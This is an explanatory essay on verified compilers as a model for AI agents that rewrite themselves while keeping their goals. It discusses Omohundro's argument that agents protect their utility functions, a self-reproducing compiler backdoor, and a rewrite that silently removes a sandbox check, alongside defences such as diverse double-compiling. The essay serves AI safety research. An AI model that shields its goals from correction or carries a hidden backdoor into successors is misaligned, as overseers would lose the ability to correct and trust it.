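# Verified compilation as a model for goal-preserving self-modification

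## How is a self-rewriting agent like a compiler?

A compiler translates programs, usually from a language that people find convenient to write into the machine code that a processor runs. A verified compiler has a computer-checked proof that the translated program behaves only in ways the original program allowed. Some AI safety researchers see this as a model for a harder case, an agent that rewrites its own code. Such an agent may change many times, faster than its makers can follow, and the researchers hope its goals will stay the same through each change, as a program's meaning does through compilation. Whether this hope is reasonable depends on what a compiler proof guarantees and on what a goal is.

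### Programs, compilers and proofs

Two programs can have different texts but the same meaning. One may double a number by adding it to itself and another by multiplying it by two, and nobody who sees only the inputs and answers can tell them apart. Computer scientists define meaning precisely with a formal semantics. CompCert is a verified compiler for the language C, and its *Context and motivations* describes a semantics as a mathematical relation between programs and their possible behaviours. Observable behaviour here includes the inputs and outputs of a run and whether the run ends, goes on for ever or fails, but not its running time or memory use. A program can have several possible behaviours on the same input because a language may leave some choices open, such as the order in which the machine evaluates the parts of an expression.

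A specification is a formal statement of which behaviours are acceptable. The doubling program's specification is that for every input *n*, the output is 2*n*. A program can violate its specification because its author made a mistake, or because a compiler bug introduced an error when translating a correct program. Semantic preservation rules out errors of the second kind. It is the theorem that B(output program) ⊆ B(input program) whenever the compiler produces an output, where B(P) is the set of observable behaviours of a program P. So if every behaviour of the input program meets some specification, every behaviour of the output program meets it too.

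Testing cannot establish a theorem like this, because a compiler accepts infinitely many programs and testers try finitely many. People therefore prove it in a proof assistant, such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle or Lean, where people or programs write proofs and a small kernel checks them. The user specifies what a piece of code should do and then proves that it always does so, including, as Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*, in the odd cases that no tester thought of. Finding such a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is easy because a formal proof is a sequence of applications of rules from a fixed list, and the checker only has to confirm each application (Chlipala 2026, *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*).

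The weak point is the specification, because a proof shows that code meets it but not that it captures what people wanted. Chlipala (2026) warns in *Formal Verification* that when it doesn't, people may be worse off than before, because the proof gives them a false sense of security.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

In AI research an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of some goal. Its policy is the rule that fixes what it does after any given course of observations. A utility function puts the goal into numbers, with a higher number for a more desirable outcome. An agent with utility function U picks the action *a* that has the greatest expected utility,

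EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o* and P(*o* | *a*) is the probability the agent gives to *o* if it does *a*. Self-modification is an action like any other, except that it changes the agent's own software or hardware. A rewrite is one change an agent makes to its own program, and the successor is the agent that results.

Some forms of self-modification are already engineering practice. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys systems that revise their own outputs, train on data they generate and increasingly conduct AI research. Other systems adapt their own harness, the software that supplies a model with instructions and tools. Only some of these systems rewrite themselves in the strict sense, since revising an answer doesn't change the program that produced it.

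An agent that can change anything about itself may still leave its goals alone. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost any sufficiently advanced system will protect its utility function, because it evaluates a proposed rewrite with the utility function it has now. By that measure, a successor with other goals will usually do badly for the rest of its existence. In a 2008 conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro imagined a book-loving agent that takes on the goal of burning books at an arsonist's suggestion. Suppose its present utility is the number of books that survive, and it expects a thousand to survive if it stays as it is and none if it accepts the suggestion. Accepting scores worse because the agent judges both outcomes by its present utility function, even though its successor would rate the burning very highly.

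Omohundro allowed three exceptions to his claim that agents will try to preserve their utility functions. A utility function might refer to itself, for instance by rewarding time during which the stored function is set to zero. It might take up so much storage that the agent gains by deleting parts it never expects to use. And an agent in a conflict might gain by adding a preference for costly retaliation and showing its opponent the change, because a credible threat deters attacks. He thought the first two were unlikely in practice. The third is harder to dismiss because it requires only an opponent who can inspect the agent.

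Even where the argument holds, it shows only that an agent has a reason to keep its goals. The agent may still change them by mistake when it rewrites itself.

### From chip proofs to a self-compiling compiler

Formal proof was offered as an answer to that worry about mistakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), replies to people who thought a safe advanced AI was impossible because it could always edit its source code and break any constraint. In an argument similar to Omohundro's, Yudkowsky says that being able to change your motives does not give you a motive to do so, and that he would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy committing murder. But someone who modifies himself can also make mistakes, and here Yudkowsky turns to chip design. Engineers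 cannot patch a chip with 155 million transistors after it is made, so they prove the design correct in advance. A human chooses the next lemma (an intermediate statement on the way to the theorem), a complex theorem-prover generates a formal proof of it, and a simple verifier checks the steps.

Human mathematicians and computers can make up for each other's weaknesses. Automatic search alone faces an exponentially growing number of possibilities, a problem that human mathematicians somehow avoid. Humans overlook errors in long arguments, but a mechanical check is as reliable over ten billion steps as over ten. Yudkowsky suggested that a future AI might combine both abilities when it modifies its own code, and so remain "knowably stable in its goals" through many changes. He did not develop the idea further, but referred readers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 work on Gödel machines, hypothetical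 programs that rewrite themselves once they have proved that the rewrite is worthwhile.

A chip proof covers one design, which the engineers finish before manufacture. An agent that changes a thousand times needs a thousand such proofs, or one proof that covers all the changes. Compiler verification is attractive because it provides a general proof of this kind, which is about the compiler and holds for every program it is given. The comparison runs term by term as follows.

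| Compiler | Self-rewriting agent |
|---|---|
| Source program | Current agent |
| Compilation | Rewrite |
| Compiled program | Successor |
| Specification | Goal |

The analogy fits better in some respects than in others. A self-rewriting agent runs on a program, and a rewrite turns that program into another, as compilation does. But an ordinary compiler is separate from the program it translates, while the agent is both the translator and the program being translated. Compilation is also meant to preserve behaviour, whereas an agent usually rewrites itself to do something better than before. The most doubtful part of the analogy is the match between specification and goal, because a specification sorts a program's behaviours into acceptable and unacceptable ones, while a utility function ranks outcomes in the world, most of which lies outside the program.

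Between 2013 and 2017, logicians and AI researchers studied agents that require a proof before accepting a successor. They encountered the Löbian obstacle: a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true, so an agent that uses the system cannot fully trust a successor that reasons in the same way.

*Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* (Chlipala, 2026) proposes a verified compiler that repeatedly compiles itself as a test problem for safe self-improvement. Such a compiler is both the translator and the program being translated, and its correctness theorem covers its own source code. Chlipala argues by induction that correctness carries through any number of rounds, and notes that one verified compiler, CakeML, has already achieved verified self-compilation.

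Chlipala's case for studying the problem is partly practical. Engineers have used compilers to improve compilers for decades, so researchers can study a self-improving system that already exists. Compilers also have an unusually clear definition of correctness. Verified compilers are already in production. Chlipala helped build Fiat Cryptography, which all major web browsers use for parts of their secure-browsing code. Better compilers would also save money, since AI models run on compiled code and more efficient code needs fewer data centres. Computer security also provides real adversaries, hackers who exploit flaws to make a system act against its owners' intentions. Chlipala treats such flaws as a stand-in for a rogue superintelligence because researchers can study them with little danger to the outside world.

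He asks for three features, and together they go well beyond existing verified compilers:

- The compiler can compile itself.
- It uses parallel computing, on the scale familiar from deep learning, to search large spaces of alternative programs for good ones.
- Its proof covers functional correctness and also whatever other requirements turn out to matter, such as keeping one user's code secret from another.

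The demand for search reflects practice, since people speed up AI software by trying many designs when they cannot go straight to a good one. CryptOpt, a project that Chlipala describes in the preceding essay of the same series, is a small precedent. It makes random changes to cryptographic assembly code, times the variants on the actual hardware and keeps the fastest. A formally verified checker then establishes that this variant computes the same mathematical function as the original program, so nobody has to trust the search. Chlipala thinks a language model could propose the variants instead. The chip proofs divide the work in the same way, but with an inventive human in place of the random process.

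In 2008, Yudkowsky objected that evolutionary programming was unsuited to this purpose because the code it produces does what people ask most of the time but may do other things too. A verified check on every winning program also answers this objection, at least where someone can state exactly which function the code should compute, as they can in cryptography. Chlipala concedes that extending such guarantees to the full scope of AI safety will take much more work. Compilers make a good test problem because they have a clear correctness condition, which an agent acting in the world tends to lack.

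### A robot with four situations

A much smaller example shows where the difficulty begins. The controller of a warehouse robot reads two facts, whether a person is ahead and whether the battery is low, and issues one of three commands: go, stop or charge. It must stop if a person is ahead. It must charge if the way is clear and the battery is low. Otherwise it may go or charge.

| Person ahead? | Battery low? | Acceptable commands |
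|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Stop |
| Yes | No | Stop |
| No | Yes | Charge |
| No | No | Go or charge |

A controller that always gives the same command for the same readings assigns one of three commands to each of the four situations, so there are 3⁴ = 81 such controllers. Exactly two meet the specification. They differ only when the way is clear and the battery is fine, where one gives the command to go and the other gives the command to charge.

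Suppose the robot runs the controller that goes, and considers a rewrite. A faster program with the same four responses raises no difficulty, and a program that goes when a person is ahead is clearly unacceptable. The other acceptable controller is the difficult case. A checker that compares it with the specification will accept it, but it never issues the command to go, so the robot would stay at its charger, endangering nobody and moving no boxes. A verified compiler could produce this successor from a source program that left the choice open, but not from the controller that goes, because that program allows only one response when the way is clear and the battery is fine.

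Yudkowsky distinguishes technical failure, in which code does not work as its makers think it does, from philosophical failure, in which they succeed in building the wrong thing. The idle robot is a small example of philosophical failure, because its code meets a specification that omits deliveries. Its makers could fix this case by adding deliveries to the specification, but only because somebody noticed the omission.

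If the robot keeps rewriting its controller, with a proof for every rewrite, which properties provably survive to the thousandth successor? Does preserving those properties mean the robot has kept its values?

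## What does a verified compiler preserve?

A program that rewrites itself a thousand times is sure to keep only the properties that every rewrite preserves, so this section begins with one translation and its proof. The oldest compiler proof is short enough to give in full. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, an overview of CompCert by its main developer, dates the proof to 1967 and its first machine check to 1972.

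### A compiler for sums

*Verified compilation* (Blazy, 2023), a lecture course on CompCert, uses a source language with three kinds of expression: a number *n*, a variable *x*, and a sum of two smaller expressions. A state *s* gives each variable a value. The target machine has a stack, a pile of numbers that it can reach only from the top. It has three instructions: "push *n*" puts *n* on the stack, "load *x*" puts the current value of *x* there, and "add" replaces the top two numbers with their sum.

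| Expression | Its value in state *s* | Its compiled code |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | *n* | push *n* |
| *x* | *s*(*x*) | load *x* |
| *a*₁ + *a*₂ | value of *a*₁ plus value of *a*₂ | code for *a*₁, code for *a*₂, add |

For the expression 2 + *x* the compiler produces three instructions. If *x* is 3, they run as follows.

| Instruction | Stack afterwards, top first |
|---|---|
| (start) | empty |
| push 2 | 2 |
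| load *x* | 3, 2 |
| add | 5 |

The source language also gives 2 + *x* the value 5, so the compiler has passed one test. The theorem covers every expression *a* and every state. If the machine starts with an empty stack and runs the code for *a*, it ends with only the value of *a* on the stack.

This statement is too weak to prove directly. It covers only an empty starting stack, but when the machine reaches the second half of a sum, the stack already holds the value of the first half. The proof needs the stronger statement that, whatever the stack π holds at the start, running the code for *a* leaves π as it was with the value of *a* on top. The proof is by induction on the structure of the expression. It establishes the statement first for numbers and variables, then for a sum, assuming it holds for both parts.

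- **Number.** The code is "push *n*", which puts *n* on top of π, and *n* is the value of the expression.
- **Variable.** The code is "load *x*", which puts *s*(*x*) on top of π, and *s*(*x*) is the value of the expression.
- **Sum.** By the assumption about *a*₁, its code leaves the value of *a*₁ on top of π. The assumption about *a*₂ holds for every stack and so for this one, and the code for *a*₂ adds the value of *a*₂ on top. The final "add" replaces these two numbers with their sum, which is the value of *a*₁ + *a*₂ by definition.

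Every expression combines numbers and variables in finitely many steps, so the statement holds for all expressions. Taking π to be empty gives the theorem. It does not cover speed, so a compiler that put "push 0, add" after every sum would still satisfy it, even though the code would be slower.

### Three definitions of correctness

A sum always has one value. A C program may have several possible behaviours, and it may also run for ever or crash, so "the same result" needs a more careful definition. Leroy writes S ⇓ B to mean that the program S can run with observable behaviour B. The strictest requirement on a source program S and its compiled program C is that they have identical behaviours:

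for all B, S ⇓ B if and only if C ⇓ B.

This is too strict for real compilers. Suppose a variable starts at 0, a function *f* adds 1 to it and returns the result, and a function *g* subtracts 1 and returns the result. In C the expression f() + g() may come out as 1 or as −1, because the language does not fix which function runs first. A compiler has to choose an order, and the compiled program then has one behaviour where the source program had two. Leroy therefore settles on inclusion:

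if S is safe, then for all B, C ⇓ B implies S ⇓ B.

A program is safe if none of its possible behaviours "goes wrong" by reaching an operation that the language doesn't define. The semantic preservation described in the previous section requires the source program to be safe. A safe source program allows every behaviour of its compiled program.

Users of a compiler usually care about something else, namely whether the program they run does its job. Let Spec be any condition on a single behaviour, and write P ⊨ Spec if P is safe and all its behaviours satisfy Spec. Preservation of a specification is then

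S ⊨ Spec implies C ⊨ Spec.

Inclusion guarantees that C satisfies every specification that S satisfies. Suppose S ⊨ Spec. Then S is safe, so every behaviour of C is also a behaviour of S. No behaviour of S goes wrong and every one satisfies Spec, so the same is true of C's behaviours. The argument doesn't depend on which specification Spec is, so it covers specifications that nobody had thought of when the compiler's developers wrote their proof.

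A compiler that preserves one specification doesn't necessarily preserve the program's behaviour. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) gives the example of a program that has to print a prime number. If the source prints 7 and the compiled program prints 11, the compiled program still meets the specification but behaves differently. Similarly, the warehouse robot's idle controller meets a specification that its predecessor met, but behaves differently.

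The looser standard also has a drawback, because a proof that a compiler preserves one specification may have to be redone from scratch when the specification changes. Requiring the compiler to preserve all specifications brings back the inclusion requirement, since "does only what S could do" is itself a specification that a safe S meets.

### When the source program goes wrong

The condition that S must be safe is important and easy to overlook. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the 1999 C standard, including following a null pointer and overflowing a signed integer. If a program can do any of these things, inclusion gives no guarantee about what the compiled program does.

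Compilers use this freedom. In one of Blazy's examples, a program divides 1 by 0 and never uses the result. The compiler deletes the division, so the compiled program ends normally although its source goes wrong. Another program reads the third element of a two-element array. The compiled code doesn't check the bounds, so it usually prints whatever number is stored there and continues. The semantic preservation theorem in CompCert's manual allows such cases because it guarantees that the compiled program's behaviour "improves on" one that the source program allowed.

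The result isn't always an improvement in the ordinary sense. Yang and colleagues describe a case from Google's Native Client, software that confines untrusted code to a sandbox. A routine cleanup of the source code introduced a shift by 32 places on a machine with 32-bit integers. C leaves the behavior of such a shift undefined, and the compiler turned a sandbox safety check into an instruction that does nothing, as C permits. An agent with one such operation in its code could lose a safeguard in the same way, through a rewrite that satisfies the definition. The theorem about the rewriter is therefore useful only if someone separately shows that the agent's present program is safe, either by static analysis (automatic examination of the code without running it) or by a proof.

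### Matching two runs step by step

Induction on the structure of a program worked for sums because evaluating a sum always ends. A loop may go round any number of times or for ever, so CompCert's proofs follow the run of the program instead. At each moment a program is in some state, consisting of its position in the code and the contents of its memory. The prover defines a relation ~ between states of S and states of C and shows three things:

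- The starting states match.
- If two states match and S takes a step, C can take a step with the same inputs and outputs, and the states they reach match again.
- If S has finished with some result, the matching state of C has finished with the same result.

The middle condition is called a simulation diagram because people draw it as a square:

```
S₁  ~  C₁
↓      ↓
S₂  ~  C₂
```

Placed end to end, such squares carry the match from the start of a run to its end, or along it for ever.

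The hard part is choosing the relation. A processor has only a few registers, its fastest storage, so a compiler has to let several variables share one. Leroy's relation requires a variable to equal the contents of its register only while the program may still read the variable's current value, because requiring equality at all times would rule out sharing. The two programs may therefore differ internally in any way that can no longer affect what they do.

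These squares show that C can do whatever S does, but inclusion requires the converse, that S can do whatever C does. The converse follows if C is deterministic, because C then has only one possible behaviour in given surroundings, and the behaviour of S, which is among C's, must be the same one.

Optimisation removes steps, so suppose the diagram lets C take no step when S takes one, provided the states still match. This is reasonable when the compiler has deleted a useless instruction, but it would also allow a compiler to translate "while true, do nothing" into "do nothing". S would run for ever and C would stop, yet the states would still match after every step of S. Leroy calls this infinite stuttering.

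The solution is a measure, a natural number attached to each state of S that must fall whenever S takes a step and C doesn't. If the compiler has deleted two consecutive instructions, the measure can count the deleted instructions still to come, falling from 2 to 1 to 0, after which C must take a step. Natural numbers can't fall forever, so if S takes infinitely many steps, C must as well. The faulty translation of the empty loop has no such measure, because S returns to the same state on each iteration and that state's number would have to be smaller than itself. For an agent that is meant to keep running, the measure rules out a successor that simply halts.

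An agent that rewrites itself does so while it is running, and a just-in-time compiler similarly optimises a program while the program is running. The compiler often relies on a guess, such as "this variable will be 7", and goes back to the original code if the guess fails. A later lecture, *Verified compilation* (Blazy, 2024), describes a machine-checked proof for a compiler of this type. The proof uses one simulation inside another. The outer simulation matches the running system to the source program, and it requires that an inner simulation between the current version of the code and the original always holds. Because each version is compared with the original program, errors cannot build up from one version to the next. A later section covers long chains of rewrites in general.

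### Three places to put the proof

Leroy models a compiler as a function Comp that, for each source program, returns either OK with some compiled code or an error. The compiler is verified if there is a formal proof that, for all S and C,

Comp(S) = OK(C) implies S ≈ C,

where ≈ stands for whichever notion of preservation its developers have chosen. A compiler that answers every program with an error satisfies this, since it never says OK. Leroy points out that it counts as verified "although useless". A rewriter that refuses every change would likewise preserve an agent's goals without fail, and the agent would never improve. Whether a compiler accepts the programs people need is a question of quality, and they settle it by testing.

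The most direct design is to prove the compiler correct once. The equivalent for a self-rewriting agent is a theorem about the part that produces rewrites. Once that theorem is proved, no individual rewrite needs checking. Proving it takes a lot of work. According to Leroy's overview, CompCert's proof development took about three person-years and 42,000 lines, of which 14% were the compiler itself, 10% the definitions of the languages and 76% the proof. Changing the compiler can also require new proof work, which is awkward for an agent trying to improve its own rewriter.

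Translation validation leaves the compiler unproved and checks its output. After each translation, a second program, the validator, compares S and C and returns true or false. If the validator is proved to return true only when S ≈ C, then the unproved compiler and the validator together form a verified compiler in the sense above, provided that a result of false always produces an error. CompCert does this for part of its register allocation. An unproved routine decides which variables share a register, using a heuristic that would be hard to prove correct, and a small proved routine checks that no two variables that need separate places got the same one. If the check fails, compilation stops. CryptOpt, from the previous section, has the same structure, with a random search and a verified checker.

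This suits a self-improving agent because the part that invents rewrites can be arbitrarily clever or obscure. The drawback is that a sound validator must reject some correct rewrites, because whether two arbitrary programs behave alike is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers the question correctly in all cases. An ingenious improvement is probably more likely to be rejected than a routine one.

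In proof-carrying code, the producer sends each program with a proof, and the user's checker verifies the proof before the program runs. The proof usually shows that the program meets a fixed specification, such as never touching another program's memory, and doesn't relate it to any source program. This makes the design the most permissive of the three. It would accept the idle robot controller, which a validator would reject.

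| | Verified rewriter | Translation validation | Proof-carrying code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the proof | Every rewrite the rewriter can produce | Every rewrite the validator accepts | One successor |
| Work at each rewrite | None | Compare successor with predecessor | Find a proof and check it |
| What people must trust besides the language definitions | The proof assistant, and the tools that make the proved rewriter executable | The validator, or, if it has a proof, the proof assistant and the tools that make it executable | The proof checker and the specification |
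| Idle robot controller | Cannot arise | Fails the check | Passes the check |

The designs overlap. If a compiler attaches a full proof of S ≈ C to its output, the validator only has to check that proof. Leroy also shows that a verified compiler can in theory produce certificates for proof-carrying code, but each would be huge because it would contain the correctness proof for all source programs.

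All three depend on a formal definition of what programs in the relevant languages do, and two projects can disagree about that definition. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) quotes Gernot Heiser, lead designer of the verified operating-system kernel seL4, on why his team does not rely on CompCert. The two projects use different logics, and Heiser could not be certain that they make the same assumptions about C. He thought it safer to compile with GCC, an ordinary compiler, and validate the result. An agent that combines components verified by different projects would run into the same problem.

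### What testers and auditors found

The best evidence that a proof about a formal model makes the real compiler much more reliable comes from Yang and colleagues. They built Csmith, a program that writes random C programs, and used it for three years. They compiled each random program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared checksums of the program's variables. If one compiler's checksum differed from the majority, that compiler was probably wrong. The comparison works only if each test program has a single meaning, so Csmith avoids all 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and writes programs whose results don't depend on the choices that C leaves to the compiler.

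The team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Of these, 79 were in GCC and 202 were in LLVM, another widely used compiler. GCC's developers classified 25 of the GCC bugs as serious enough to block a release. Every compiler the team tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. For example, one version of GCC miscompiled a comparison so that the program treated 1 as greater than 255.

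CompCert was among the 11, and it too had bugs. Six of them silently produced wrong code, and all six were in the front end, which prepares the source text and which nobody had proved correct at the time. Two more came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The assembler, which turns CompCert's output into binary code, caught both. Csmith found no bugs in about six years of processor time in the middle of the compiler, where the optimisations are and where all the other compilers had bugs.

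CompCert optimises less than its rivals, which leaves fewer places for errors, but this can't fully explain the result because GCC still had two wrong-code bugs and LLVM nine with optimisation switched off. The testing was also incomplete, since Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, recursion or dynamic memory, and random tests can miss rare errors in any part of a compiler. Even so, the bugs found in CompCert were in parts the proof did not cover, as one would expect if the proof prevented errors in the parts it did cover.

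Monniaux and Boulmé came to the same conclusion eleven years later by a different method. They reviewed everything in CompCert and two of its offshoots that people have to trust, including the history of past corrections. They found no problems in the verified parts. Most of the problems were in the last stage, where unproved code writes out the processor's instructions as text. In one offshoot, this code printed "and" for the rare instruction "nand", which gives the opposite answer. In CompCert, a routine for copying memory produced wrong code on four kinds of processor, and no tool reported an error. They remark that specialists in proof assistants give this dull stage much less attention than other parts of the trusted base, where no bugs turned up.

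One of their findings matters more for a self-rewriting agent than for a compiler. Some of CompCert's instructions stand for short sequences that overwrite certain registers, and the formal specification lists which. The list was incomplete for three kinds of processor. Apparently this never caused wrong code, because CompCert kept nothing important in the unlisted registers. But if a developer had added a standard optimisation that relied on one of those registers keeping its value, the new compiler would have produced wrong code even though all the proofs still passed. An error in the trusted base can therefore be harmless for years until a fully proved improvement depends on it, and an agent that continually improves itself will keep creating such dependencies.

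The proof assistant Coq has had about one critical bug a year, including one that let users prove a false statement using a type with more than 255 cases. Monniaux and Boulmé think it highly unlikely that CompCert's developers would hit such a bug without noticing and end up with a false theorem that testing also misses. Their argument is persuasive for a small team of careful people, but less so for an automatic search that tries millions of rewrites and keeps whatever the checker accepts.

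CompCert is now an industrial product, and its developers released version 3.17 in February 2026. According to the manual, proofs cover about 90% of the compiler's algorithms, including every optimisation, and the correctness theorem combines a chain of 15 proofs, one for each pass over the program. The proofs still do not cover assembling or linking. Compiled code from CompCert runs about twice as fast as code from GCC without optimisation, and roughly 10% slower than code from GCC at its first optimisation level.

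In early 2026 the compiler also qualified for use in a flight computer of the ATR 42 and 72 aircraft. *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026), an announcement by AbsInt, which sells CompCert, describes this as the first time that developers of critical avionics software could claim certification credit for their choice of compiler. A proof about the source code can now replace some tests of the compiled code. This relies on preservation of a specification, since engineers establish S ⊨ Spec and the theorem then implies that the compiled code also satisfies Spec.

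### Goals the agent meets and goals it does not

The same implication applies to an agent's goals when the agent makes a proved rewrite, so far as a goal is a condition on single behaviours. If the present agent meets the goal in every possible run, so does its successor. If the present agent fails the goal in some possible run, the implication doesn't establish whether the successor meets it.

A warehouse robot might have a faulty controller that heads for the charger instead of stopping when a person is ahead and the battery is low. Its program fixes one response for each combination of these two conditions, so inclusion forces the successor to give the same four responses, including the faulty one. If the program had allowed either stopping or charging in that situation, the successor might always stop, but the theorem would also hold if it never did. Proof-carrying code, by contrast,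 requires only a proof that the successor meets the specification, so a faulty robot could adopt a correct successor if something supplied both the successor and its proof.

The theorem may not cover a goal even if the agent meets it. Some goals, such as secrecy, depend on comparing several possible behaviours and need separate treatment. Others depend on things the formal model leaves out, such as running time. If the original agent takes a millisecond to work out that it should stop for a person and its successor takes a minute, their behaviour is still the same under the model.

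## What happens when a verified compiler compiles itself?

A compiler proof is usually about source code, but a processor runs an executable, the file of machine code that some compiler has made from that source. If that compiler is faulty or has been sabotaged, the executable can be wrong even when the proof is correct. A famous demonstration showed that a compiler that compiles itself can preserve such a fault indefinitely, even though no other compiler takes part.

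### A fault with no trace in the source

Ken Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), his Turing Award lecture, introduces the problem with a harmless example. C programmers write \n for the character that starts a new line, and the compiler replaces it with a number. The C compiler is itself written in C, so the line of its source that handles \n can return \n. The number comes from the executable that compiles the source and appears nowhere in the source itself. To add a new symbol, \v for a vertical tab, a programmer first writes the number 11 into the source, compiles it once, and then replaces the 11 with \v. Each later executable gets the number from the one that compiled it.

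A backdoor can persist in the same way. Thompson changed the compiler so that when it compiled the Unix login program, it added a second password that he knew. When it compiled its own source, it added both changes to the new compiler. After one compilation he could restore the original source, and every compiler later built with that executable would still contain the backdoor. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code. He added that the same trick would be harder to find in an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode.

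Security researcher David A. Wheeler collects later evidence in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, the web page for his 2009 dissertation. Thompson did install his compiler on colleagues' machines. A bug made it grow by one byte with each recompilation. Colleagues noticed this and experimented until they broke the self-copying part, perhaps without realising what it was. In 2009 a virus began infecting installations of the Delphi compiler, which then infected every program they compiled. Similarly, a hidden fault in a self-rewriting agent's first rewriter can pass to every successor, even though reviewers approve each successor's source.

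### Comparing two builds

Wheeler developed a test for such faults from an idea of Henry Spencer's, and called it diverse double-compiling. Let A be a suspect compiler executable, s the source that supposedly describes it, and X(s) the output when executable X compiles s. The tester picks a second compiler T and compiles twice:

B₁ = T(s), then B₂ = B₁(s).

The tester then compares B₂ with A bit by bit. B₁ usually differs greatly from A, because different compilers produce different machine code from the same source. But if T translates s correctly, B₁ does what s describes, so B₂ is exactly what the compiler described by s produces from its own source. B₂ therefore matches A if that compiler also produced A from s, but differs if A contains Thompson's backdoor. If an earlier compiler with different source produced A, the tester first compiles that earlier source with T.

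The test requires the compiler described by s to be deterministic, but T needn't be. T may also be slow, buggy or malicious, as long as no bug or malicious code in it affects this compilation. The tester can choose T after the attack, so an attacker would have to corrupt many compilers in advance. Wheeler formally proved the method and tried it on four compilers, including GCC and a small Lisp compiler with a deliberate backdoor, which the test detected.

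The developers of GNU Mes, a small C compiler meant as a starting point for building a whole operating system from source, later used the test. They rebuilt Mes on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC and got identical files. Wheeler considers this only limited evidence, because the three systems share a lot of code.

A compiler that passes Wheeler's test may still be harmful. In 2016, programmers discovered that Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly inserting telemetry calls into the programs it compiled. Wheeler says his test would not typically detect this, because passing shows only that the executable corresponds to its source. A compiler proof shows that the source meets its specification, so the two methods complement each other.

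### Running the compiler inside a proof assistant

The developers of CakeML, a programming language based on Standard ML, also proved a theorem connecting their compiler's source code to its executable. They verify the compiler in the proof assistant HOL4. In *CakeML* (2014), Kumar, Myreen and colleagues described what they believed was the first bootstrapping of a formally verified compiler, which means using the compiler to compile itself. In *Self-compilation and self-verification* (2016), Kumar calls the method proof-grounded bootstrapping.

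A verified compiler can compile itself only if its source language is rich enough to express the compiler. The language of sums in the previous section is too simple for this. CompCert cannot compile itself because it compiles C but is written in the language of the proof assistant Rocq. Fiat Cryptography can't either, as Chlipala explains in *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, because the part of Rocq's language that it compiles is too small to write the compiler in.

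The bootstrap has four steps.

1. **Define the compiler as a function.** The developers define a mathematical function, compile, inside the logic. It takes a program and returns a list of instructions. They prove the correctness theorem: for every program *p*, compile(*p*) behaves as *p* does.
2. **Translate the function into a program.** A tool turns the definition into *q*, a program in CakeML, and proves a certificate theorem: *q* computes the function compile. In Kumar's first example, *q* consists of 247 declarations. Nobody has to trust the tool, because the proof assistant checks the proof it produces.
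3. **Evaluate the function on that program.** The proof assistant works out compile(*q*) by replacing each function with its definition and simplifying until only a concrete list of instructions, *m*, is left. Every replacement is a logical inference, so the result is a theorem: compile(*q*) = *m*.
4. **Combine the theorems.** The correctness theorem holds for every program, and so for *q*. It follows that *m* behaves as *q* does. Since *q* computes the function compile, *m* computes it too.

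The compiler for sums gives the simplest example of the third step. To evaluate compile(2 + *x*), the proof assistant applies the rule for sums, which gives the code for 2, the code for *x* and "add". It then applies the rules for numbers and variables and gets "push 2, load *x*, add". The calculation for CakeML is of the same kind but much longer. In the first version, *m* was a list of simple bytecode instructions, which another verified translation turned into machine code for x86-64 processors, the type in most desktop computers.

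No compiler executable compiles the compiler in these steps, so a corrupted one cannot reproduce itself. Kumar asks whether Thompson's trick could still work. An attacker would have to corrupt the proof assistant so that it either evaluates this one compiler wrongly or substitutes other machine code when someone exports *m* to a file. According to Kumar, researchers on an earlier project, Verifix, distrusted execution inside a theorem prover and instead reviewed the bootstrapped code by hand.

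The same method works for programs other than compilers. Suppose engineers prove that a CakeML program for the warehouse robot always stops it when a person is ahead, and then evaluate compile on that program inside the logic. They can derive a theorem that the resulting bytes make the robot stop, with the qualification about memory discussed below. Myreen (2021) explains in *The CakeML Project's Quest for Ever Stronger Correctness Theorems* that the final theorem does not mention the compiler. The robot's users therefore don't need to trust the compiler.

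### The theorem and its assumptions

The 2014 system is an interactive loop that reads, compiles and runs a program one piece at a time, printing each result. Bootstrapping produced most of the machine code, including the parser and the type checker. The developers used other methods to verify the rest, such as the memory manager and the arithmetic on large integers.

The theorem of Kumar and colleagues assumes that an x86-64 machine starts with this code loaded, enough accessible memory for the code and data areas, and a finite input. One of three things then happens:

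- The machine finishes, and its output is one that the definition of CakeML allows for that input.
- The machine runs for ever after producing some finite output, and the definition allows that too.
- The machine stops with an out-of-memory error.

CakeML sets no limit on the size of a list or an integer, but a real machine has finite memory, so some programs have to fail. Myreen calls the third outcome, running out of memory, an "irritating get-out clause". As stated, the theorem would hold even for a system that always reported that it was out of memory, much as CompCert's theorem would hold for a compiler that rejected every program. Myreen and his colleagues have since developed a way to prove limits on how much memory particular programs use, which rules out the third outcome for them.

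Users must still trust the model of the processor, the proof assistant, the software that runs the proof assistant, and the step that copies the machine code out of the theorem. Kumar describes the processor model as naive because it covers only some of the processor's instructions and treats memory as one flat array, although operating systems give each program its own virtual memory. Other proof assistants could recheck the proof, but the evaluation step makes it extremely large.

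A C program of about 30 lines also has to load the code into memory, and an ordinary unverified compiler compiles that program. Thompson's attack therefore still has an entry point, although a much smaller one. The operating system must also read input and write output correctly. Finally, users must trust the specification, which is the formal definition of CakeML. The developers intended CakeML programs to give the same results in existing implementations of Standard ML, but they did not prove that they do.

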